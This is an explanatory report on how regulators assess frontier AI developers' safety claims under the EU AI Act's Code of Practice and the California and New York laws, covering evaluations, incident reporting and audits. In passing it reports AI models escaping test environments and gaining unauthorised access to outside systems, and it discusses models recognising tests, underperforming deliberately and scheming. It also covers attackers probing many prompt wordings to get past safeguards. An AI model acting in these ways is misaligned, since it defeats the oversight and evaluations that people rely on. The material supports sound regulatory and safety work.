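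Federal agencies acted more slowly. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay the national road-safety regulator $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports. In November it admitted giving that regulator a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December. Losing permission to operate probably hurt Cruise far more than the fines.

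Suspension was a realistic option partly because few people depended on Cruise, and its passengers could take other taxis. A regulator would find it much harder to withdraw an infusion pump used in thousands of hospitals, even if it had lost all trust in the manufacturer. Regulators can prepare for such cases by limiting how quickly a new product spreads while the evidence is weak, and by requiring the firm to submit a withdrawal plan before approval. Prompt and complete incident reports, which some laws now also require from AI developers, should be a condition of approval, so that the regulator can act on a misleading report without first proving that the product is dangerous.

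## What frontier AI developers must document and what regulators have asked

As of December 2026, developers of the most capable AI models must document their safety work for officials in the European Union and California. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. None of these laws requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. Regulators can read the documents and ask questions, but people may already be using the model by then.

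### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act sets two levels of duty for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Article 53 covers all providers, meaning the firms that put such models on the market. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), they must document certain information for authorities and for firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content used to train the model.

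Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most advanced models could cause. These providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and intrusion.

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's AI Office could not enforce them for the first year.

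Article 55 doesn't specify which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable. Harmonised standards supply those details for many other products, but none exists for general-purpose models, so the Act lets providers rely on a code of practice until one does. The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) fills this role. Independent experts led the drafting, and developers, civil society and other specialists commented.

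A provider that signs the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance, but under the Code's own terms, following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A provider that doesn't sign must show "alternative adequate means" of meeting its duties, and the Commission decides whether they are adequate. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects providers either to sign or to comply with the Code's three chapters another way. A developer that refuses to sign therefore probably has to answer much the same questions, but without an agreed format.

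### The safety framework

A developer that signs the Code's safety chapter writes two main documents. The safety framework describes how the firm handles severe risks across all its models, and the Model Report applies this to one model. The Code requires the framework to cover:

- when the firm will run quick evaluations during a model's development and use
- how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, and why its method is sound
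- which safeguards it would need at each level of risk
- when it expects to have a model riskier than any it has built so far
- whether outsiders, including governments, influence its decision to go ahead
- who in the firm is responsible for which risks
- how it will update the framework

The firm must define "risk tiers" for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and there must be at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. For example, a firm might place a model in tier 1 for cyberattacks if it can exploit well-known software flaws, in tier 2 if it can break into a poorly defended company unaided, and in tier 3 if it can do the same to a bank. The firm must also leave a safety margin in case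 its evaluations missed some ability or its safeguards fail.

The firm chooses these tiers itself, so it sets the standard its own evidence must meet. A British offshore operator also writes its own safety case, but HSE publishes how far the cost of a safety measure must exceed the benefit before the operator may leave it out. The Code has no such figure and allows risk estimates as loose as "moderate", so two developers could set very different limits on acceptable risk. The AI Office receives each framework unredacted within five business days of the firm adopting it, so it can at least compare them and ask the more lenient firm for its reasons.

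### The Model Report

The Model Report is close to a safety case. Its central part is a detailed justification of why the model's risks are acceptable, and the firm must list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Safety engineers would call those conditions defeaters. Under the Code, the report should also include the evaluation results relevant to the risks, an explanation of how the firm obtained them, a comparison of the risks with and without safeguards, any available reports by outside evaluators, and the firm's plans for developing the model over the next six months.

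The firm must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These let an assessor see, for instance, whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because the test software crashed. Five is a small number. If 10% of the attempts in an evaluation went wrong in this way, the chance that five random samples include at least one of them is

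1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%,

compared with 96% for 30 samples. The AI Office can ask for more, and for any evaluation that the firm's argument depends on heavily, it should.

The firm must also revise its Model Report when something seriously undermines the justification, such as further training, new tools or a serious incident. If the firm is making the change deliberately, it must finish the revision before customers get the new version. A rule like this would have applied to the stronger version of Boeing's MCAS software. For its most capable models, the firm must normally send an updated report every six months, compared with every five years for an Australian offshore platform.

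The firm must give the AI Office its first report by the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the Office considers the firm to be acting in good faith and has received an interim version. So an assessor who finds a flaw in the report's argument will usually be asking the firm to restrict or withdraw a product that is already on sale. The firm publishes only a summary of the report, and only as far as this is necessary for assessing or reducing the risks.

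### Comparing a model with an older one

A developer can skip some of this work if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The rule resembles the FDA's test for medical devices, with the reference model as the predicate. Under the Code's second appendix, a model can be the reference for a particular risk if it went on the market before the Code's safety chapter was published in July 2025, or if its developer has completed a full risk assessment and sent the AI Office a Model Report. The developer making the comparison must know the reference model well and have no reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable. The Code assumes that developers know their own models well enough.

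The developer then compares the two models:

1. It looks for any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm. The FDA similarly asks whether a new technology raises different questions of safety.
2. It runs quick benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The new model must score no higher than the reference, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
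3. It checks for known differences in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially raise the risk, and for any other reason to think the new model more dangerous.

Suppose a developer makes a smaller, cheaper version of its best model. On a benchmark of hacking ability, the original scores 68 and the cheaper model scores 61. If the cheaper model also passes the other two steps, the developer doesn't need outside evaluators to test it for this risk. If the comparison holds for every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates.

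The rule repeats one weakness of the 1976 medical device law. A model from before July 2025 can serve as a reference even though the AI Office has never received a Model Report on it, much as hospital gowns shipped before the May 1976 cut-off could serve as predicates. The third step has a different problem, because a developer that has barely examined its new model will know of few differences. For example, a criminal might find it easier to get around the cheaper model's refusals, and capability benchmarks would not show this.

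In other respects the rule is stricter than the FDA's. If a developer relied on a comparison for one model, that model probably can't serve as the next reference, because a reference must have been through the full assessment. The Code isn't explicit about this, but if this reading is right, the rule prevents a long series of small declines in safety. A recalled device usually remains a valid predicate, whereas an AI developer whose reference model loses its status has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. When a model is clearly more capable than all its predecessors, the developer has no reference to compare it with and must complete the full assessment.

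### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, was the first American state law aimed specifically at the safety of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, these developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the firm uses standards and best practices, sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and reduces the risks. Unlike the EU's Code, the law doesn't require measurable tiers.

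Large developers must also update the framework every year, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk and protect whistleblowers, according to ZwillGen (2025). They must publish a transparency report about their models and report any critical safety incident within 15 days.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026. She had objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and the amendments brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). They also cut the maximum penalties by 90% (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). The Act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York (quoted in *New York Finalizes RAISE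 Act for Frontier AI Models*), so it can apply to a Californian company.

| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Main documents | Framework and Model Report | Framework and transparency report | Published safety protocols |
| First incident report | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
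| Maximum penalty | 3% of annual sales | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The incident deadlines in the EU column come from the Code. For a developer with sales of $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, or 600 times California's $1 million maximum for one violation. A $1 million penalty would have little effect on such a company's finances, but the company might lose customers after a public finding that it had broken its own safety rules.

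Illinois has a similar law, SB 315. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, says SB 53 inspired frameworks in New York and Illinois.

### Which laws required a report in July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). This is probably because the statute counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury.

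The EU's Code classifies incidents differently and gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved, whether or not anyone was hurt. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to a report that OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act.

So officials in Brussels had a basis for requiring a report, but officials in California, OpenAI's home state, did not. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that California made a mistake by settling for the narrower law after Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047. New York's 72-hour deadline will help only with incidents that meet the law's definition. A regulator that wants early warning should also ask about near misses, which take little effort to report and happen more often than disasters. The Code treats a near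 miss as a possible reason to revise a Model Report, but sets a reporting deadline only for serious incidents.

### What the AI Office has asked

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information from firms, evaluate their models, require them to take particular measures, and fine them. The Office also opened a channel for whistleblowers.

On 24 August the European Commission sent its first formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that they went to some developers of the most advanced models, but not to those the Commission had already held close discussions with. The Commission asked how firms protect their models from theft, by people or by an AI, how much access outside evaluators get, what firms do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. Separately,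 it asked more than 30 companies about copyright. A firm that ignores a first request can expect a second, and then a fine if it still doesn't answer.

In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their security incidents, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Anthropic had disclosed that one of its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies had already voluntarily provided documents, which the AI Office found insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

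In November, the Commission asked further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the two companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Under the Code, signatories are already meant to include this kind of information in their Model Reports, such as when a model's written reasoning has become harder for people to read. An assessor who still has to ask may have received a report with too little detail, or may be checking a good one against the news.

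On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.

The Commission may not have the power to act on these incidents. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both companies' models escaped during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questions whether the Act covers such escapes, and Constantin reports that lawyers say the exemption puts testing outside the Act's scope. People familiar with the Commission's thinking argued that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk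 during internal research. The Code's signatories promise to manage risks throughout a model's life, including its development, but a voluntary code can't extend the law. If the lawyers are right, the Commission can't fine a developer for what happens in a test that ends before release, even though a model may be least predictable at that stage.

### OpenAI and its own risk tiers

One public dispute over SB 53 concerns a promise rather than an accident. In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, the document the law requires. In it, OpenAI says it will assess each new model for the four risks in the EU's Code and place the model in one of three tiers for each risk. OpenAI has committed to safeguards for every tier.

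The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, says OpenAI broke California's AI safety law at least three times in 2026 (Nolan and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The system cards, the safety documents released with them, didn't mention the tiers.

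OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, and rated GPT-6 Astra "critical", the highest level, for cyberattacks. OpenAI calls that framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements.

This defence is stronger for cyberattacks than for loss of control. Readers who know that Astra reached the top level for cyberattacks already know most of what a tier would have revealed. But according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control, so no older rating can stand in for the missing tier. The omission is awkward because the company's models had escaped from a test environment two months before Astra's release.

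Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI assigned the tiers without publishing them, decided that its older ratings were equivalent, or never assessed loss of control in the way it promised. In the first case, the dispute is about disclosure. An official could distinguish these cases by asking for the internal record of each tier, including its date and who approved it. A record would support OpenAI if it was made before the release, but not if it was made after the complaint.

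A court could settle all this without considering whether GPT-6 Astra is safe. Under SB 53, the test is the firm's own framework, so the court would first ask whether the firm did what it wrote. A judge can compare a promise with a record far more easily than decide what "reasonable" AI safety is, and the developer can't complain that it lacked fair notice of a rule it wrote. A promise to assign a tier from one to three is also specific, whereas the order against LabMD failed because it was too vague to enforce.

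The drawback is that a firm can avoid violations by promising less. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan and Forlini. A developer that had written only that it would "consider" loss of control would have been hard to accuse of a violation. If the Midas Project is right about three violations, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million. Other companies may still conclude that a specific framework is a legal risk, and they can make theirs vaguer at each annual update. American meat inspectors had the same difficulty with weak food safety plans.

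In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Hardly any company had set a numerical limit on the risk it would tolerate or specified the capability level at which it would pause development.

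The researchers chose the criteria, and different criteria would give different scores. They also graded only what firms had written down, and a firm may do more than that. The assessment dates from before SB 53 took effect and before OpenAI published its tiers, so some frameworks may have improved since. Still, under most of these frameworks, a developer could have kept every promise without giving an assessor any way to tell when it would stop.

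### The argument for disclosure first

SB 53 rests on the idea that governments don't yet know enough to write detailed rules. The Carnegie report calls this an evidence dilemma because a government that acts too early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. Disclosure is meant to produce the missing evidence. Developers know the technology best, so the law leaves them to design their own safeguards and publish their reasoning, and gives public bodies the means to check it. The report doesn't regard SB 53 as sufficient and calls on California to strengthen outside evaluation and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Some of the report's contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the subject, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the California Office of Emergency Services.

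Critics think governments trust developers' claims more than they check them. In November 2026, three European civil society groups, joined by researchers and two members of the European Parliament, wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. Uuk reports that they want the EU to be able to check those claims itself, for example on computing power and evaluation results. They also want the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, the removal of models from the market. The gaps ECHA found in companies' chemical files support the case for checking.

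The first year of SB 53 gives each side some support. The Midas Project could make its complaint only because OpenAI had to publish a framework, and before 2026 a developer could have dropped such a policy without breaking any law. In that case, disclosure worked as intended. But the law did not require a report on the Hugging Face hack, even though the hack was exactly the sort of evidence the law was supposed to collect. Californians learned about it because OpenAI chose to tell them.

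The AI Office already has the legal power to test a model itself, so the critics' complaint in Europe is mostly about staffing. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the strictest duties. They advised the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and to pay technical experts well above normal government salaries, since they could otherwise work for the companies they would be assessing.

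## Judging AI evaluation results as safety evidence

Much of the evidence in a Model Report comes from evaluations, which are planned tests of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or whether safeguards can stop it. One success in an evaluation is enough to prove that a model has a dangerous ability. If the model fails, the assessor has to work out whether it lacks the ability or the test failed to bring it out.

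### Three claims and the evidence each needs

In their 2024 proposal for AI safety cases, Buhl and colleagues described three arguments that a developer could make. Applied to computer hacking, they are:

- **"The model cannot do this."** The developer has to switch off the safeguards, give the model good tools and plenty of time, and show that it still can't break into a network.
- **"Safeguards stop it."** The model could break in, but it refuses such requests, or filters block them. The evidence has to come from a red team, people who try to get past the safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute, AISI, points out that a red team's failure is reassuring only if the team was capable and had a good reason to succeed.
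- **"The model does not tend to do it."** The model could break in and nothing prevents it, but it doesn't choose to. The developer has to observe it in realistic situations, including some where hacking would help it finish a task.

A test result that supports one safety claim may be no evidence for another. A model that refuses every hacking task scores zero, and so does a model that knows nothing about hacking. A zero score therefore doesn't show that a model lacks the ability to hack. The assessor should ask which claim each result is meant to support.

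AISI wrote in 2024 that existing models lacked the abilities needed for certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, so capability evaluations were enough evidence of safety for those risks. OpenAI has since rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" for cyberattacks, so developers can no longer make that argument for every risk. The developer of such a model has to rely on safeguards or on the model's tendencies, which are harder to test than its capabilities.

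### AI safety cases from 2024 to 2026

Buhl and colleagues illustrated their proposal with a sample case based on inability. Its objective was to keep the chance that the system would cause an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in 10 million per year. By the rule of three, showing this through observation alone would take about 30 million years without such an event. In the sample case, experts instead set "red lines" for dangerous abilities, and evaluations were used to show that the model stayed below them. The case allowed for a year of improvements in prompts and tools, after which the developer would have to write a new one. The weakest step is the inference that a model below the red lines also meets the one in 10 million target, because no evaluation tests it. Buhl and colleagues did not present the sample as sufficient, and said that a developer must explain why staying below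 its thresholds makes the risk acceptable.

AISI began sketching safety cases for more advanced models at about the same time. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues later acknowledged in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* that nobody could yet write a full and correct one.

In a safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. To cause such harm, a model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and a basic awareness of its own situation, and tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

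In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six outside reviewers question whether severe harm requires such stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike passed ordinary controls and crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The crash shows how much damage one accepted change can do, but it was an accident, so it doesn't prove that a saboteur could do the same unnoticed.

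The reviewers also asked whether the test results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They found moderate support for the narrow claim that the model performed poorly on DeepMind's stealth tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. They could not find a definition of "severe harm", a description of the tools the model would have, or a full hazard analysis. Google may have had these without publishing them. The reviewers also could not tell whether Google had used the safety case to decide whether to release the model.

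The review took about four person-months. If ten developers each sent two reports a year covering four risks, and each risk took that much work, the AI Office would need

10 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 320 person-months a year,

or about 27 full-time assessors.

Safety engineers had raised a more basic objection in March 2026. Feakins and colleagues argued that AI safety cases mostly concern a finished model, which the developer calls safe because tests found nothing wrong. In aerospace, engineers make a system safe through decisions at every stage of its design, and testing is only part of the evidence. An AI developer could similarly explain what it did about weapons-related text in the training data, and continue to manage the risk until it retires the model. Feakins and colleagues also criticised a published template in which evidence sat directly below a claim, with no argument to connect them.

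Their criticism is fair, but their remedy will be harder to apply to AI than to engines. They accept that many quantitative methods from safety engineering may not work for systems this unpredictable. A record of careful design decisions is therefore useful, but an assessor still needs tests to find out whether the decisions worked.

People can also rely on a good safety case without understanding it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that developers make decisions quickly and that AI can now write convincing documents that nobody has thought through. They propose that decision-makers show they can explain, reason through, challenge and revise the case, and predict what would happen if part of it changed. Decision-makers would also list what they don't understand and say whether the decision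 depends on it.

The researchers tried this method on an imaginary robot manufacturer that wanted to use an AI coding agent. They found so many problems that they changed the decision from whether to use the agent to whether to pay for more safeguards and evidence. However, they did not test any real decision-makers, so nobody knows how well executives and officials understand the safety cases put to them. An assessor could start by asking the executive who approved a Model Report which result matters most, and what the company would do if that result were wrong.

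### Why a low score may be misleading

Elicitation is how evaluators try to bring out a model's full ability, for example with better prompts, tools or further training. If they do it badly, the model seems safer than it is. In work cited by *Frontier Lag* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that differences in elicitation affected results on certain agentic tasks much more than differences between model versions did.

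*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much models improve when they can work for longer, using more tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, evaluators typically stop at about 64,000 tokens. McFadyen and colleagues allowed 5 million and let the models submit several answers. Larger budgets substantially improved results on this exam and on tests of mathematics, software and hacking. Newer models usually achieved more with the larger budgets than older ones did, so a test with a fixed budget can understate the danger more with each new generation of models.

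In some runs, the researchers told the models whether each answer was right. A hacker gets similar feedback, because a break-in either works or doesn't, but someone making a biological weapon might not. An assessor should ask for a graph of the score against the number of tokens. If the score is still rising at the end, the developer has not found the limit of the model's ability.

A small calculation shows why elicitation matters so much. Suppose an assessor thinks there is an even chance that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A model without the ability would score zero 95% of the time, but because the prompts are poor, a model with it would also score zero 60% of the time. After a score of zero, the chance that the model lacks the ability is

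0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.60) ≈ 61%.

If better elicitation cut the 60% to 10%, the same score would raise the chance to 90%. These inputs are guesses, but the assessor can ask for evidence about the second. For example, the developer could apply the same method to a model known to have the ability and report how often the method reveals it.

Some tests also differ too much from real use. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) examined how test format and the software through which a model works affect measurements of its safety. The paper predicts that multiple-choice tests will misjudge the risk from a model's knowledge of weapons. It did not test this directly, but the concern is reasonable, since choosing the right answer from four is different from guiding someone through weeks of laboratory work.

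### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test could hide an ability or behave unusually well. It could also behave badly because its actions in a simulation have no real consequences. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) tested how well 12 models could tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use. A model's score is roughly the chance that it rates a random evaluation as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing would score 50%, and the models scored between 76% and 89%. The newest models tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than their predecessors. All three companies have since released stronger models, which can probably recognise tests even more reliably.

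This experiment measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted or act on it. The evidence on whether such thoughts change behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. In another study, which used models that anyone can download, the same kind of change had at most a small effect on their answers.

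Developers often count how often a model's written reasoning mentions that it may be in a test. Li and colleagues regard such counts as a minimum, because a model can recognise a test without writing it down. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

An assessor can ask the developer to compare the model's behaviour in tests with anonymised records of real use. When the developer can examine the model's internals, researchers can also weaken the signals associated with recognising a test and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If it behaves much worse, its good test results are weak evidence of safety.

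### Repeated runs and average scores

Developers often run the same test several times, but the extra runs may add little information. In *EarthRecord* (2026), a test of AI agents that answer questions about satellite images, Claude Opus 5.5 attempted 226 questions three times each. It was right every time on 193 questions, never on 20, and once or twice on 13. Overall, it failed in 76 of 678 runs, or about 11%. If every run had an independent 11% chance of failure, the number of questions it failed all three times would be about

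226 × 0.112³ ≈ 0.3,

not 20. The model consistently found certain questions hard, so repeating a question mostly tested the same weakness again. Ten refusals of one harmful request similarly reveal little about how the model would respond to a different one.

Average scores also hide how much a model's answers can depend on the wording of a question. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports the effect of rewording questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The typical model solved about 94% of the problems in their original wording and 98% in at least one wording, but only 78% in every wording the researchers tried. It solved at least one rewording of 64% of the problems it had originally failed, and failed at least one rewording of 18% of those it had originally solved.

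An assessor should judge a developer's claim by the most relevant extreme result rather than the average. If the developer says that the model can't do something, the relevant result is the model's best from any prompt wording, because a criminal can try them all. If the developer says that safeguards work, it is the safeguards' worst result.

### What the Code requires of evaluations

The EU AI Office's Code addresses most of these weaknesses. In a full risk assessment, a signatory's evaluations must meet three conditions:

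- They must have internal validity, so that the results are accurate for the test itself. The developer can show this with large samples, repeated runs under different conditions, and checks that the model did not see the answers in training.
- They must have external validity, so that the results are a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test. The developer might document how the test differs from real use.
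- Others must be able to reproduce them with the same data, code and conditions.

The Code requires elicitation to be at least "state of the art" and to reduce the risk that a model deliberately underperforms. Elicitation must also match what the relevant criminals could do and the tools that ordinary users are likely to have. Evaluators should have access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, if one exists. The Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. A developer that relies on safeguards must test them against people who try to remove or bypass them.

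The Code doesn't specify a minimum number of trials, a maximum failure rate or a token budget. This lets methods improve, but it also lets a developer choose a small test and call it adequate. The assessor has some grounds to challenge that choice, because the Code defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, beyond accepted best practice. A developer that still uses a single small token budget would find it hard to explain why it ignored the findings of McFadyen and colleagues.

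### No harmful completions in 1,000 attempts

Suppose a developer reports that 1,000 attempts to obtain dangerous instructions produced no harmful completions, meaning no answers that would help someone cause harm. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound is 3 ÷ 1,000 = 0.3% per attempt. If users make a million similar attempts a day, the result is consistent with up to

1,000,000 × 0.003 = 3,000 harmful completions a day.

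The true number could be zero, and the calculation is about a million attempts to get dangerous instructions, not a million ordinary conversations. Even so, a clean result that sounds impressive does not rule out a serious problem.

The bound itself may be too low. If the 1,000 attempts were 100 requests repeated ten times each, and all ten repeats always gave the same result, the developer really had only 100 trials. The bound would be about 3%, or 30,000 completions a day. Statisticians estimate in-between cases with

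effective trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where n is the total number of attempts, m is the number of repeats per request, and ρ is the correlation between repeats. If ρ is 0.5, the 1,000 attempts are worth about 182 trials and the bound is 1.6%. The developer can't estimate ρ from a test in which every result was the same, so it needs data from a test with some failures.

If the person or program grading the answers misses one in five harmful completions, the upper bound on the rate of harmful completions rises from 0.3% to 0.375%. The developer must also have tested the version that people use, with the same tools and safeguards.

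The calculation fails altogether if users adapt. Suppose only one wording in 10,000 gets past the safeguards. The developer would have a 90% chance of finding none in 1,000 random attempts. But someone with a program that tries 10,000 wordings has a

1 − 0.9999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

chance of finding at least one, and can then share it. If 10,000 people a day use that wording and it works half the time, they get 5,000 harmful completions, well above the supposed maximum of 3,000. The developer may have counted honestly, but the test assumed that users would keep choosing their wordings at random.

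A better evaluation of safeguards would measure how much work it takes to defeat them. The developer could report how many hours a skilled red team needed, what access it had, and whether its method worked for other requests. The assessor should also ask how quickly the developer notices and blocks a method that people are sharing. In this example, a method would produce 10,000 harmful completions if it lasted two days and 150,000 if it lasted a month.

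### One Model Report claim from start to finish

In a hypothetical example, a developer releases Kestrel Mini, a cheaper version of its best model. According to its Model Report, Kestrel Mini stays below tier 2 for cyberattacks, which the developer defines as the ability to break into a poorly defended company unaided. The model tried to break into 12 simulated company networks, five times each, and never succeeded. It could use up to 2 million tokens per attempt.

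The assessor first needs an acceptance test. The assessor can start with the developer's own threshold, but should ask what "poorly defended" and "unaided" mean, when the developer chose those definitions, and why a model below tier 2 would be acceptably safe. The relevant documents are the dated safety framework, any earlier drafts of the tier, and the risk analysis behind it. If the developer changed the definition after seeing the results, the assessor should apply the earlier one.

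Before reading the developer's argument, the assessor should list ways Kestrel Mini could contribute to an attack. For example, a criminal with modest skills could help the model whenever it gets stuck. The developer's claim covers only what the model can do "unaided", so the claim could be true even if the model is dangerous. The assessor should ask for the developer's list of attack scenarios, a description of the tools that customers can connect to the model, and any tests in which people worked with it. The developer should also state how long it expects the claim to hold, since a new tool could make it false.

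The numbers come next. If all 60 attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 5%. If the five attempts on each network always had the same result, there were only 12 independent trials and the bound would be

1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 22%.

The assessor should ask how far the model got in each attempt, because a model that reaches the last stage of a break-in is closer to succeeding than one that fails at the first. The developer should repeat the test with better tools and a much larger token budget. It should also train a copy of the model on hacking tasks, which could reveal an ability the original was hiding. If outsiders soon found that the developer's previous models could do more than it had reported, the assessor should require a larger safety margin for this claim.

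To check that the documents are true, the assessor should request the complete logs, the identification number of the model version tested, and the computing records. Nobody can read all 120 million tokens the 60 attempts could have used, but the assessor can read the end of each log to see whether the model refused, crashed, ran out of tokens or simply failed. The computing records provide a separate check, much like the records of PIP's silicone purchases. If they show that the developer used 300 million tokens on this test, the assessor should ask what happened in the runs the report left out.

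The regulator then uses the answers to make a decision. Since Kestrel Mini is already on sale, refusal means requiring the developer to restrict or withdraw it.

| Question | Supports acceptance | Supports limits | Supports refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the threshold fit the danger? | It also covers criminals who help the model | It covers only the model acting alone | The developer weakened it after testing and can't justify the new version |
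| What happens with more tokens and better tools? | Progress stops far short of a break-in | Progress is still rising | The model breaks in and safeguards don't prevent misuse |
| Could the model be hiding an ability? | Extra training makes little difference | The results are unclear | Extra training reveals the ability and the developer has no working safeguard |
| Do the records match the report? | Yes, including the failed runs | A few runs crashed and need repeating | The developer hid successful runs |

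Suppose the developer repeats the test with 50 million tokens per attempt. Kestrel Mini still never completes a break-in, but it gets through an average of 14 of 20 stages, up from nine, and its progress has not levelled off. The logs are genuine, and extra training makes little difference. The developer has not tested the model with a human helper.

The assessor should not accept the claim as written, because the model is getting close to the threshold and the missing test concerns a likely form of misuse. Limits on the model's use would be reasonable if they work. The developer could reserve hacking tasks for security firms whose identity it has checked, have a red team test that restriction, and run the missing test within a month. It should also repeat the evaluation before it adds tools or raises the token limit. If the red team easily gets around the restriction, the assessor should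 require the developer to suspend access until it has a working safeguard.

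## Independent checks on AI developers' safety claims

To check a claim like the one about Kestrel Mini, an assessor needs the developer's logs, its computing records and the model. Few outsiders have seen all three, and developers have mostly decided who gets access and on what terms.

### Who checks, and what they can see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how outsiders assessed AI developers up to December 2025. Most evaluators could only send a model questions, as any customer can. Those with more access usually worked under confidential contracts, and developers could influence the timing, scope and publication of the findings. Nearly all the assessments examined one model at one point in time. Few covered how the company made decisions about safety or whether its monitoring worked.

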